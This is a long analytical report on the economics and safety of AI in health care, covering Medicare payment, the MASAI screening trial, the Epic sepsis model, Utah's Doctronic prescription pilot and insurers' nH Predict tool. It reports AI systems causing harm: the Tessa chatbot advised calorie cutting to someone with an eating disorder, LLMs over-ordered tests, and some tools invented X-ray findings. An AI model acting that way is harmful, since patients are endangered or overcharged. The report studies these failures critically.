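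Sita Kottilil and Amol Navathe of the University of Pennsylvania's Leonard Davis Institute argued in *Health Affairs* in January 2026 that Medicare's payment rules have a basic flaw when applied to AI. Medicare sets fees by the time and skill a service takes, but one more use of an AI system costs almost nothing. Getting a CPT billing code doesn't require evidence that the service improves patients' health. Hospitals can get a temporary supplement for new inpatient technology, but only if the technology adds substantial cost, which may encourage developers to charge more.

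Navathe compares AI to prescription drugs, which are also expensive to develop and cheap to supply. Unlike drugs, though, AI can change after approval, so a fixed price may stop matching its value. He wants AI to meet a clinical benefit standard, and points to an existing Medicare policy, Coverage with Evidence Development, which pays for a promising treatment only if patients take part in an approved trial or registry. This policy deals with untested use more directly than the other payment routes discussed here, because the payer funds the use and the measurement together. Medicare has seldom used it because it is slow and complicated. Navathe thinks Congress may need to give Medicare new powers.

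PHTI's proposals put more weight on lowering costs. Payers would pay for AI only where it improves on the care patients get now, through better results, lower total cost or wider access. They would hold back part of the money until results were available. Rates would start high to attract early adopters, then fall as use and evidence grew. The weakness of starting with high rates is that payers would offer the most money when they knew the least about accuracy. Holding back payment helps only where somebody can measure the result and trace it to the software, and PHTI concedes that this is hard in primary care, where patients have several conditions and see several providers.

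Vakili and his colleagues propose paying doctors for managing a patient's care with the software, at a rate based on how complex the care is, so that they wouldn't lose income when a visit took half as long. This would remove doctors' reason to avoid AI, but the payer would get little of the saving. *CMS Issues CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (Hananoki, Bucshon and Franco, 2026) reports that Medicare asked in July 2026 for comments on reforming how it codes and values services.

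### Does cheaper AI make care cheaper?

The arithmetic so far has covered only the cost of doing a task, but the software may also change how much care a patient gets. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) describes a study of what that change would cost, published in *NEJM AI* that October. Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues gave 24 AI systems the notes from 200 real outpatient and emergency visits, with names removed. Each system read how the patient had presented and wrote a care plan, which the researchers compared with the plan the treating physician had documented.

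According to Healthtech Analytics' *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026), the notes came from MTSamples, a public collection. Separate language models extracted the orders from each plan so that the researchers could price them at 2026 Medicare rates. Across the 20 general-purpose models, the average plan cost $314, or 3.2 times the physicians' $97, with averages for individual models ranging from $209 to $599. Plans from the systems built for medicine were no less expensive.

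Tests accounted for $105 of the $217 difference, and extra referrals to specialists accounted for about the same amount. Physicians had ordered no tests in two-thirds of the visits. In those visits, the models added tests 45% to 79% of the time, depending on the model, and these were often routine blood panels. Telling the models to be careful with money narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Nobody followed the models' recommendations, so the study can't show whether the extra care would have helped. Some of it probably would have, since nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and included something the physician had left out. The physicians had an advantage because they had seen the patients and could judge that someone looked well, while the models had only text. Physicians may also have ordered things that they didn't record in the note. But the gap is so large that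 it would probably remain after some correction for these differences, and it matters most when AI replaces clinicians. The researchers warn that using these systems without a clinician to make the final decision "could carry the full excess we measured". A clinic that saved $100 of a doctor's time on each visit would then add $217 of tests and referrals, mostly paid for by someone else.

Other studies have found AI saving money. Medical Economics reports that a Microsoft diagnostic system, tested on 56 difficult cases, was right about four times as often as physicians, at 19.1% lower cost per case, though the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. *MedAction* (2026) trained a model to order tests step by step. On 100 hard cases it ordered about $1,011 of tests per case and was right 70% of the time, against $1,162 and 62% for OpenAI's older o3-mini. These results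 are compatible with the study of care plans, because everybody orders tests in a difficult case and the skill is in choosing them well. In most of that study's 200 ordinary visits, the physician thought no test was needed, but the models tended to order tests anyway. Since ordinary visits are far more common, savings on hard cases may not make up for the cost of those extra tests.

Designers can adjust how freely an AI system spends on care, but someone has to decide how freely it should. Owens and Bettelheim report that Bob Wachter, the physician quoted earlier, writes that a system built to do everything for each patient would lead society towards bankruptcy, while one built to economise would revive talk of "death panels". He proposes that the software show clinicians several options with the trade-offs of each. A fee-for-service hospital and an insurer would presumably prefer different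 defaults.

Fee-for-service can also raise spending when every reading is cheap and accurate. In the scan example, an AI aid lets the radiologist read two scans in the time she used to spend on one. If doctors order enough scans to fill her day, the practice's profit rises from $10 to $52, and the payer's bill from $50 to $100. The extra spending may be worthwhile if patients had been waiting for those scans. Caroline Pearson, PHTI's director, makes this point in an interview, *Why fee-for-service could push AI's health care costs up, not down* (Shryock, 2026). She worries about AI that brings in more revenue per visit without more patients or better results. She says this is already happening with remote patient monitoring, where patients send in readings from home and AI often analyses them before a clinician does.

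Such a fee is hard to withdraw once companies depend on it. Medicare planned to stop paying for remote monitoring by outside companies, but put this off until 2029 after an industry outcry (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years*).

AI has so far increased spending most clearly through billing. AEI's *AI's Uncertain Cost Effects in Health Care* (2025), from an American think tank, cites an estimate that existing AI could save up to $360 billion a year, but adds that hospitals and doctors can use the same tools to raise their income. For instance, AI note-taking saves doctors time but also finds services they might have forgotten to bill. Pearson told Axios in July 2026 that AI was clearly increasing administrative spending, but that on the clinical side "it could go either way".

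### Useful AI that earns nobody a fee

Others complain that payment rules keep good AI out of use. Nick Reber's company sells employers tools for steering patients to better and cheaper doctors. Reber (2026), in *A misread MRI led to my spine surgeries*, argues that an imaging centre with AI and a small team of expert radiologists could read scans faster, more accurately and for much less money, but that almost nobody builds one. Most patients who need an MRI reach their annual deductible anyway, so a cheap scan saves them little, and they go where their doctor sends them. He cites a study of 46 million exams in which the average American radiologist read about 49 a day in 2024, the same as in 2018.

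Reber has something to sell, and the flat figure may have other explanations, such as more complicated scans or tools that weren't yet good enough. The figure is also evidence, at least up to 2024, against the fear that AI would lead radiologists to read ever more scans, because if software had doubled their speed, they should have been reading more.

PHTI gives the example of Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts that built a programme in which patients measured their blood pressure at home, an algorithm guided their treatment, and staff without clinical licences helped them under pharmacists' supervision. The programme showed promise, but the hospital system struggled to expand it, partly because the programme had no lasting source of payment. Fewer than one in four American adults with high blood pressure have it under control, so many patients who can't join such a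 programme aren't getting good care from a doctor instead.

Fee-for-service isn't the only obstacle, because ACOs have also been slow to adopt these tools even though they share in any savings. PHTI cites a national survey of 276 organisations with ACO contracts, published in 2023, in which only a third had adopted digital technology for treating opioid addiction, and those used it alongside ordinary care, not in place of it. PHTI blames the cost of reorganising work, clinicians' resistance to change, and the difficulty of proving which tool produced a saving. Pearson told Shryock that ACOs also hadn't found the evidence of better results convincing enough. A hospital paid for each service can justify a tool by the revenue it brings in, but an ACO has to believe that the tool will improve patients' health and lower the total cost of their care.

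## Where has AI done a professional's work well, and where has it failed?

The best evidence for substituting AI for professionals comes from breast screening, where researchers ran a large randomised trial inside a working screening programme. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each *mammogram*, an X-ray of the breast, because one reader misses too many cancers. Double reading takes a lot of their time. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites figures from Germany, where screening found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016 despite double reading.

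The Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In the standard arm, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI arm, a program called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. All of these radiologists could see what the software had found.

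Reading work fell by 44%, about what one would expect if a tenth of scans scored 10, because 100 scans would then need 110 readings instead of 200. Radiologists in the AI arm also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an early safety check of the trial's first 80,033 women. Detection was 6.1 per 1,000 in the AI arm against 5.1, and 1.5% of women in each arm had a false alarm. The researchers concluded only that detection hadn't fallen.

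Some tumours would never have harmed anyone, so finding more cancers isn't always good. Most of the extra cancers found with AI were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes, which the position paper takes as a sign of real benefit. A better test is to count *interval cancers*, which appear between screenings, often because a reader missed them. The trial's 2026 paper in *The Lancet* reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a 12% reduction that could easily be chance. The trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported reading was no worse than double reading by more than a set margin.

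Sensitivity rose by 6.7 percentage points, to about 80%, while specificity was 98.5% in both arms. Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening rather than from the change in interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it would have reached 78% even if the interval-cancer rate hadn't changed. If some of the extra cancers were harmless, the real improvement is smaller.

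The MASAI trial tested only version 1.7 of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on past Norwegian scans. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Neither gave it to more than about 45% of interval cancers. The upgrade looks like an improvement, but it changes which women get a second reader, and no one could have known from MASAI whether that change would help.

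### How much of the reading can AI take over?

MASAI replaced many of the second readings, but a radiologist still looked at every scan. Letting AI read some scans alone would save more money. *Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making in screening mammography* (Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) models the cost of radiologists reading everything, AI reading everything, and *delegation*, in which AI clears the easy scans and passes the rest to a radiologist. The model includes the cost of reading, follow-up tests and possible lawsuits. When AI was assumed to be as accurate as algorithms from a mammography competition, delegation was the cheapest, costing up to 30% less than radiologists alone. The ranking depends on how common cancer is and on how the cost of follow-up compares with the cost of a missed cancer.

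The model uses the cost of lawsuits to represent part of the harm of a missed cancer, so it probably estimates a hospital's costs better than society's. A hospital that rarely gets sued would find full automation more attractive than it should.

A model of this kind also can't show how radiologists will work with the software. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulated delegation on past scans and assumed that radiologists would accept every suggestion from the algorithm. In practice, they might correct some of its mistakes or overrule it when it was right.

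Full automation may find more cancers but still be worse value for money. In *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, another modelling study, AI alone missed the fewest cancers (85, against 144 in the comparison). But it raised 4,097 false alarms, and investigating these healthy women used up the savings on radiologists' wages. Total costs rose by 1.35 million Singapore dollars, and AI assisting a radiologist was better value.

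### Eye screening outside the trial

Autonomous eye screening leaves more to the AI than MASAI did, since no specialist looks at the photograph before the patient gets a result. IDx-DR did this job well in its pivotal trial. Results in ordinary clinics have since been more mixed, partly because fewer of the patients there have the disease and partly because some photographs are missing or unreadable.

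In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied Google's eye software in Thailand. Nurses took the photographs, often in rooms that weren't dark enough, and the software rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist, who could be far away, even when the nurse could see that the eye looked healthy. Rejecting a bad photograph is still much safer than guessing. In a later Thai study of 7,651 patients by Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), specialists checked the software's readings, which had 91% sensitivity and 95% specificity for sight-threatening disease.

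A clinic that buys an authorised AI eye system for adults with diabetes is buying a product its makers have tested for that job. The clinic still has to count its own unreadable photographs and make sure that the patients it refers are seen.

### A sepsis alarm and a helpline chatbot

Hospitals had much less evidence when they bought the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can kill within hours, so early warning is valuable. Epic supplies many American hospitals with their electronic records, and its model used those records to estimate each patient's risk. The company reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Hundreds of hospitals used the model before anyone outside the company had published a large test of it.

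*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis software on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The software's accuracy in separating stays with sepsis from those without, measured by the area under the ROC curve, was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At an alert level within the range Epic recommended, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were right. It also added little to what doctors already knew. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it picked out just 183 whose doctors hadn't given antibiotics in time.

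Epic replied that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. If so, the published scores didn't apply to the model a hospital had when it first switched the software on. In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients first. The new version also relied less on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. Such an order usually means that the doctor already suspects an infection, so a model that relies on it can score well without detecting cases that doctors had missed.

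The sepsis model probably did less damage because it assisted staff rather than replacing them. Nurses kept checking on patients even without an alert. If a hospital had used the software to justify fewer checks, two-thirds of its sepsis patients would have had neither an alert nor the usual checks.

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, told its helpline staff that it would close the line, and it pointed the public to a chatbot called Tessa. NPR reported that the charity cited rising demand and legal liability, and that the charity denied Tessa was a replacement. The staff, who had just voted to unionise, thought the charity was getting rid of them. Saving money may have been only part of the motive.

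*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of Tessa with 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. The chatbot led users through a body-image course, using replies its designers had written in advance. Women who used it worried somewhat less about their weight and shape. But people who contact a helpline are often already ill, and they ask whatever they like. The company running Tessa had also added generative AI, so the chatbot could compose answers that no researcher had seen. In May 2023 a user reported that it had advised her to cut 500 to 1,000 calories a day and weigh herself every week, which is dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The charity took Tessa down shortly before the helpline closed.

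### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's pilot with Doctronic, a company that offers a free medical chatbot and video visits with doctors, is harder to judge. People with long-term conditions need a prescriber to renew their medicines every few months, and the state is letting AI take over these renewals in stages. A renewal costs the patient $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026), and a video visit costs $39.

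In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, the state agrees not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic's software for a year. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The refill service opened in January 2026 and covers about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

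The patient proves who she is and photographs her pill bottle. The software looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes her to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. She can ask for a doctor at any point. Her pharmacist can see that an AI renewed the prescription and can send it back to a doctor.

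The accuracy evidence in Doctronic's proposal to have its AI renew prescriptions came from a different task, diagnosing patients and planning their treatment. Doctronic's founders and their colleagues had compared the AI with doctors in 500 online urgent-care visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these results impressed Utah's Department of Commerce and persuaded the founders that the system could renew prescriptions.

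The urgent-care study is some evidence that the AI takes a decent medical history, but poor evidence that it can renew prescriptions safely. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, which patients can describe. Renewing a drug depends more on what has changed since the last prescription, and the patient may not know. For example, her kidneys may have weakened so that her usual dose of a diabetes drug is no longer safe, and only a blood test would show it. The pharmacy database records which drugs she has collected but has no test results. The state's own review, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), points out that missing records matter most in chronic care, which is what the pilot handles. It concludes that the safety and effectiveness of AI renewals "cannot be characterized with confidence" yet.

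The memorandum also gives reasons to go ahead. Ordinary renewals are often careless too, with a covering doctor approving a queue of requests after little more than a glance. Most states already let pharmacists give a short emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and researchers have linked missed medication to some 125,000 American deaths a year. For a patient who would otherwise run out of blood pressure pills, a renewal by AI is very likely better than nothing. But people with a regular doctor can use the service as well, and their alternative is someone who can see their blood tests. The state recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video visit, but not require it.

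Under the contract, doctors check the AI less over time. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each one afterwards, when the patient may already be taking the pills. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals a month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser second phase, in which the company checks 10% of cases.

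The contract requires the company to measure how often doctors agree with the AI but sets no minimum rate. Utah was stricter with its next company, Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's AI must agree with doctors more than 98% of the time in the first phase and more than 99% in the second.

Doctronic might not have passed that test. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In most of the other 9%, the first doctor wanted more information but a second doctor didn't think it was needed, and counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 97%. But the second doctor reviewed only disagreements, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it. The doctors also worked for Doctronic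 and judged each case on what the AI had collected, so they couldn't have noticed a kidney problem that the AI hadn't asked about.

| Out of 1,000 requests at these rates | |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 720 |
| First doctor doesn't agree | 65 |
| Neither doctor agrees | about 22 |
| AI passes the request to a doctor | 280 |
| Doctor thinks this was overcautious | 87 |

The AI usually erred on the side of caution, which is appropriate for now. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Agreement with doctors should be measured again after any such change, since the current rates describe the more cautious version. The state considers the early data encouraging. Its slides for the medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, report that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, and that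 an independent evaluation has begun.

About three months into Utah's Doctronic pilot, the state Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents and no solid evidence of benefit. Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a doctor approves every prescription renewal. Even if all 250 patients in that phase are unharmed, the true rate of serious harm with that review in place could be as high as 1 in 80.

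Doctors' groups objected early. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. State officials answered that medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch, and the officials have since set up a joint working group with the board. The American College of Physicians wanted it to be clear who would be responsible for harm before anyone reduced the doctors' role.

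The critics had a good point about responsibility. The state's review found that Doctronic's terms of service said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. If a court had upheld those terms, the company would have been liable for almost none of the harm from a bad renewal. The state proposed deleting the malpractice waiver, lifting the cap for renewals and removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. It also wanted recent blood tests on file for several other drugs, including two blood thinners, although the list was supposed to exclude drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. According to the slides for the board, the pilot has since clarified liability and dropped one drug. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

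Utah has expanded its use of health AI without waiting for the results. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three more pilots in October that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026), from the same month, describes an AI that will examine people with mild-to-moderate acne and prescribe for them. The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford who sits on the state's advisory group, thinks most of Doctronic's drugs are low-risk. But in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she warns that approving one use of AI soon leads to many more than anyone had planned.

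### Scans that no radiologist reads

Some hospital leaders want to go beyond what MASAI tested and have AI read scans alone. Mitchell Katz, a physician who runs New York City's public hospitals, told a panel in March 2026 that they could replace "a great deal of radiologists" at once if the rules allowed it. Under his plan, AI would read every scan first and a radiologist would see only the abnormal ones, according to Tech Newsday's *NYC hospital chief says AI could take over some radiology work* (2026). His stated reason is cost. Demand for scans has made radiologists more expensive, and he expects "major savings", according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*.

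Radiologists called hospital CEO Katz's willingness to replace them with AI "dangerous" and "naive", according to *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now*. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports a talk in which Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* argues that replacement moves the risk to patients. Radiologists have jobs to protect and Katz has a budget to balance, so the evidence matters more than either side's confidence.

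Critics also cite Stanford research in which AI tools invented diagnoses for X-rays they had never analysed. That is alarming, but it doesn't necessarily apply to a program built to read one kind of scan. The Norwegian comparison of software versions is closer to what Katz proposes. If radiologists saw only the mammograms with the top score, about 33 of every 500 cancers that screening now finds would be missed with the newer version, and about 65 with the older one. A hospital could catch some of these by sending more scans to its radiologists, but it would save less money.

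Hospitals should also be wary of claims that AI is almost never wrong when it clears a scan. In MASAI, about 8 women in 1,000 had a cancer found at screening or before their next screening. A program that called every mammogram normal would therefore be right about 99.2% of the time without detecting any cancers.

Katz may still be right about some kinds of scan. The MASAI trial can't settle this, because a radiologist read every woman's scans. A hospital could find out by having radiologists read a random sample of the scans the AI clears and following up the women for a few years.

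### What the successes had that the failures lacked

| | What researchers tested | What buyers used or proposed | Route to a human | Check on missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | AI deciding which scans get a second reader | The same | A radiologist reads every scan | Count of interval cancers |
| Autonomous eye screening | AI reading photographs in primary care | The same, with worse photographs | Referral if positive or unreadable | Varies by clinic |
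| Epic sepsis model | Past records, by the vendor | Live alerts in other hospitals | Staff still watch patients | None published at scale until 2021 |
| Tessa | A scripted prevention course | Open conversation, as a helpline closed | The charity was closing it | A user's complaint |
| Doctronic | Urgent-care visits | Prescription renewals | A doctor for hard cases | Doctors' reviews and reported harm |
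| Katz's plan | AI alongside radiologists | AI alone on scans it calls normal | Only if the AI flags the scan | None specified |

A trial protects patients only as long as the buyer keeps using the AI as it was tested. Tessa's trial was good, but it became almost irrelevant once the users and the software changed. Referring hard cases to a human has a similar weakness, because in Utah and in Katz's plan the AI mostly decides which cases are hard. It will pass on the cases where it is unsure but not those where it is confident and wrong, which are the dangerous ones.

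The last column is therefore the most important, and it also covers what buyers are most likely to spend less on. Swedish researchers could count missed cancers because they followed the women until their next screening. A Utah patient who bleeds while taking a blood thinner renewed by Doctronic may go to a hospital that has never heard of the company, which has to report only the harm it becomes aware of. The list of failures is probably incomplete for the same reason. The sepsis model appeared to work until a university with its own data and statisticians checked it.

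## What is known about insurers' use of AI to review care?

An insurer usually saves money when it wrongly refuses to pay for care, whereas a hospital bears a small part of the harm when its software misreads a scan. In the purchase condition, the insurer's share of the harm, s, can therefore be negative for mistaken refusals, unless the patient appeals or becomes sicker at the insurer's expense. The insurer has more reason to look for mistaken approvals, because they cost it money.

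The care under review also costs much more than the reviewer's time. A stay in a *skilled nursing facility*, which provides short-term nursing and therapy after hospitalization, cost traditional Medicare an average of $16,000 in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). Software that replaced an hour of a nurse's reviewing time might save an insurer about $50 per request. Software that led the insurer to refuse one more request in every hundred would save an average of about $160 per request, less the cost of any care patients got instead.

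### How many insurers use AI, and for which steps

The fullest figures come from *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a report by NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators. Sixteen states surveyed 93 large insurers, with replies due in January 2025, and 78 of the insurers (84%) reported using AI. That figure counts any use, including marketing and fraud detection, and the survey defined AI broadly enough to include fairly ordinary statistical models. The survey covered individual, employer and student policies but not Medicare Advantage, where the best-known disputes have arisen.

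Far fewer insurers used AI for prior authorization. The survey can yield very different percentages, depending on whom one counts.

| Share of insurers | Who counts |
|---|---|
| 19% | The 18 of 93 already using AI for prior authorization |
| 29% | The same 18, leaving out the 31 insurers with no plans to use it |
| 37% | The 18, plus 16 that expected to start within a year, out of all 93 |
| 68% | Sellers of individual policies using, planning or exploring AI to approve requests (52 of 76) |

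The 29% comes from an earlier memo, NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025). Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) say in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, a Stanford policy brief, that 37% "reported using AI for prior authorization", but this matches the survey only if it includes insurers that hadn't started yet. The survey answers also conflict. Eighteen insurers said they were using AI for prior authorization, but 29 said elsewhere that they were using it to approve requests under individual policies. The true figure for early 2025 was probably between a fifth and two-fifths, and it is likely higher now because most of the insurers that hadn't started planned to.

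Insurers reported using AI to approve care much more often than to refuse it. Among the 76 that sold individual policies, 29 used it to review requests for approval and four to review them for denial. The survey's summary puts the share using AI for denials at 12%, or nine insurers, because it includes five that were still researching this use. One insurer said its model could approve a request or send it to a person, but was not meant to deny one. Others used AI to enter requests into their systems, find the relevant passages in a medical record or summarise a doctor's notes. These are the insurers' own accounts, although the states had agreed not to use them to judge whether any insurer was breaking the law.

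Software that can only approve requests may still affect which ones an insurer refuses. A human reviews the requests it doesn't approve, and may start from an AI summary. A 2024 staff report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that a committee at UnitedHealthcare, one of the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, approved an "auto authorization model" after learning that it made reviews faster and increased denials. So the number of insurers that use AI "for denial" is a poor measure of how many denials AI has influenced.

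It's also unclear how well these tools work. Mello and colleagues report that a significant share of insurers don't document their models' accuracy, and that fewer than a quarter tell doctors when they have used AI. One large insurer has adopted about 1,000 AI tools, which Mello and colleagues think is too many for anyone to oversee properly.

### What nH Predict does

The most disputed tool is nH Predict. It belongs to naviHealth, a company that manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans. The company started managing this care for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, and UnitedHealthcare's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in May 2020.

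According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing, the tool estimates how long a patient in a nursing facility will stay, how much therapy she will have, how much function she will regain, how likely she is to go back to hospital and what help she will need afterwards. It bases these estimates on what happened to similar patients. STAT, which investigated the tool in 2023, reported that it used a database of about six million people to match patients on details such as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. The tool is not a chatbot or other generative AI.

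Medicare's rules, by contrast, cover a stay in a skilled nursing facility if, among other things, the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can in practice get it only as an inpatient there. Suppose two 85-year-old women with broken hips look the same in the database, but one has a wound that isn't healing. The tool would give both the same forecast, which could be right on average while one still needed daily nursing and the other was ready to go home. Even if the forecasts were excellent, using them to end a stay would therefore be a new task, in the sense used at the start of this report.

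UnitedHealth denies that it uses the tool this way. It says its roughly 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed staff, can approve care but can't refuse it. They send doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict. The forecast, according to the company, is meant to help families and staff plan for the patient's discharge.

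However, the company also says that coordinators use the forecast to help decide when to review a stay. A patient forecast to need only a short stay may be reviewed earlier, which gives the insurer an earlier chance to stop paying. This could shorten stays even if the doctor who makes the decision never sees the forecast.

In November 2023, STAT reported that managers had set naviHealth staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length nH Predict forecast. UnitedHealth replied that the tool was only a guide and that coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria. For a 20-day forecast, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, it left almost no room for clinical judgment. If it applied to an employee's average, letting one patient stay longer meant getting another out sooner. The target would also have made the tool look more accurate than it was,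 because staff would have been working to match its forecasts. Mello and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI trained on an insurer's past decisions, which repeats past denials because its training counts them as correct.

### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a Medicare Advantage member from Wisconsin, went into hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. UnitedHealth Group admits in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that he was having physical therapy that July, that someone appealed on his behalf after the company stopped paying, and that it didn't cover the care he received afterwards. His estate and another patient's sued in November 2023, and more families joined through an amended complaint in April 2024. The plaintiffs allege, and the company denies, that nH Predict replaced doctors in deciding when coverage should end.

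In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue, which concern the insurer's written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make its decisions. These claims are much narrower than the public argument about the case, and the families could win without proving that nH Predict was inaccurate or that anyone needed the care they were refused. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the families argue, among other things, that members paid too much for insurance that came with a promise of human review. UnitedHealth could win if its doctors really made the decisions, even if many of those decisions were wrong.

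The case may still reveal a lot about how the company used the tool. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether it was designed to replace doctors' decisions (*Order*, 2026). The company must also hand over documents on the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and the performance and pay records of staff who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay. Those records could show whether the 1% target affected anyone's pay. But the court didn't require the company to disclose the tool's data, rules or source code, so the lawsuit probably won't lead to an independent test of the tool's accuracy.

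In the most recent ruling found for this case, on 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its answer to add a defence that generally stops people from challenging in court a price that a regulator has accepted. The families' deadline for naming their expert witnesses moved to mid-October. Under the timetable in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), they had until 31 December to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and the trial could start in about December 2027, but in the September ruling the court invited both sides to propose later dates. The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict was behind any denial.

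### The Inspector General's two studies

In June 2026, the Inspector General of the US health department published two studies of how Medicare Advantage plans handle requests for further care for patients leaving hospital. The studies cover 19 organisations with 86% of all Medicare Advantage members, but only requests from June 2024.

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examines requests to enter a skilled nursing facility. Plans refused 12% of these requests, and the rate ranged from 0.4% to 23% across organisations. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and plans reversed 95% of those appealed. naviHealth handled half of the requests. It refused 14%, compared with 11% when plans reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors, and plans reversed 97% of its refusals that were appealed.

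HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers two more expensive kinds of care. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities give intensive therapy, for instance after a stroke, and long-term care hospitals treat people with several serious conditions. According to KFF, plans refused 54% of requests for rehabilitation and 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals. Overturn rates were 43% for rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals, much lower than for nursing facilities.

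As a share of the original requests, wrong denials do not seem to be mainly a problem in nursing facilities, although the overturn rates alone suggest that they are.

| Out of 1,000 requests | Nursing facility | Rehabilitation | Long-term hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan refuses | 120 | 540 | 650 |
| Patient or provider appeals | 22 | 167 | 234 |
| Plan reverses its refusal | 21 | 72 | 84 |
| Nobody appeals | 98 | 373 | 416 |
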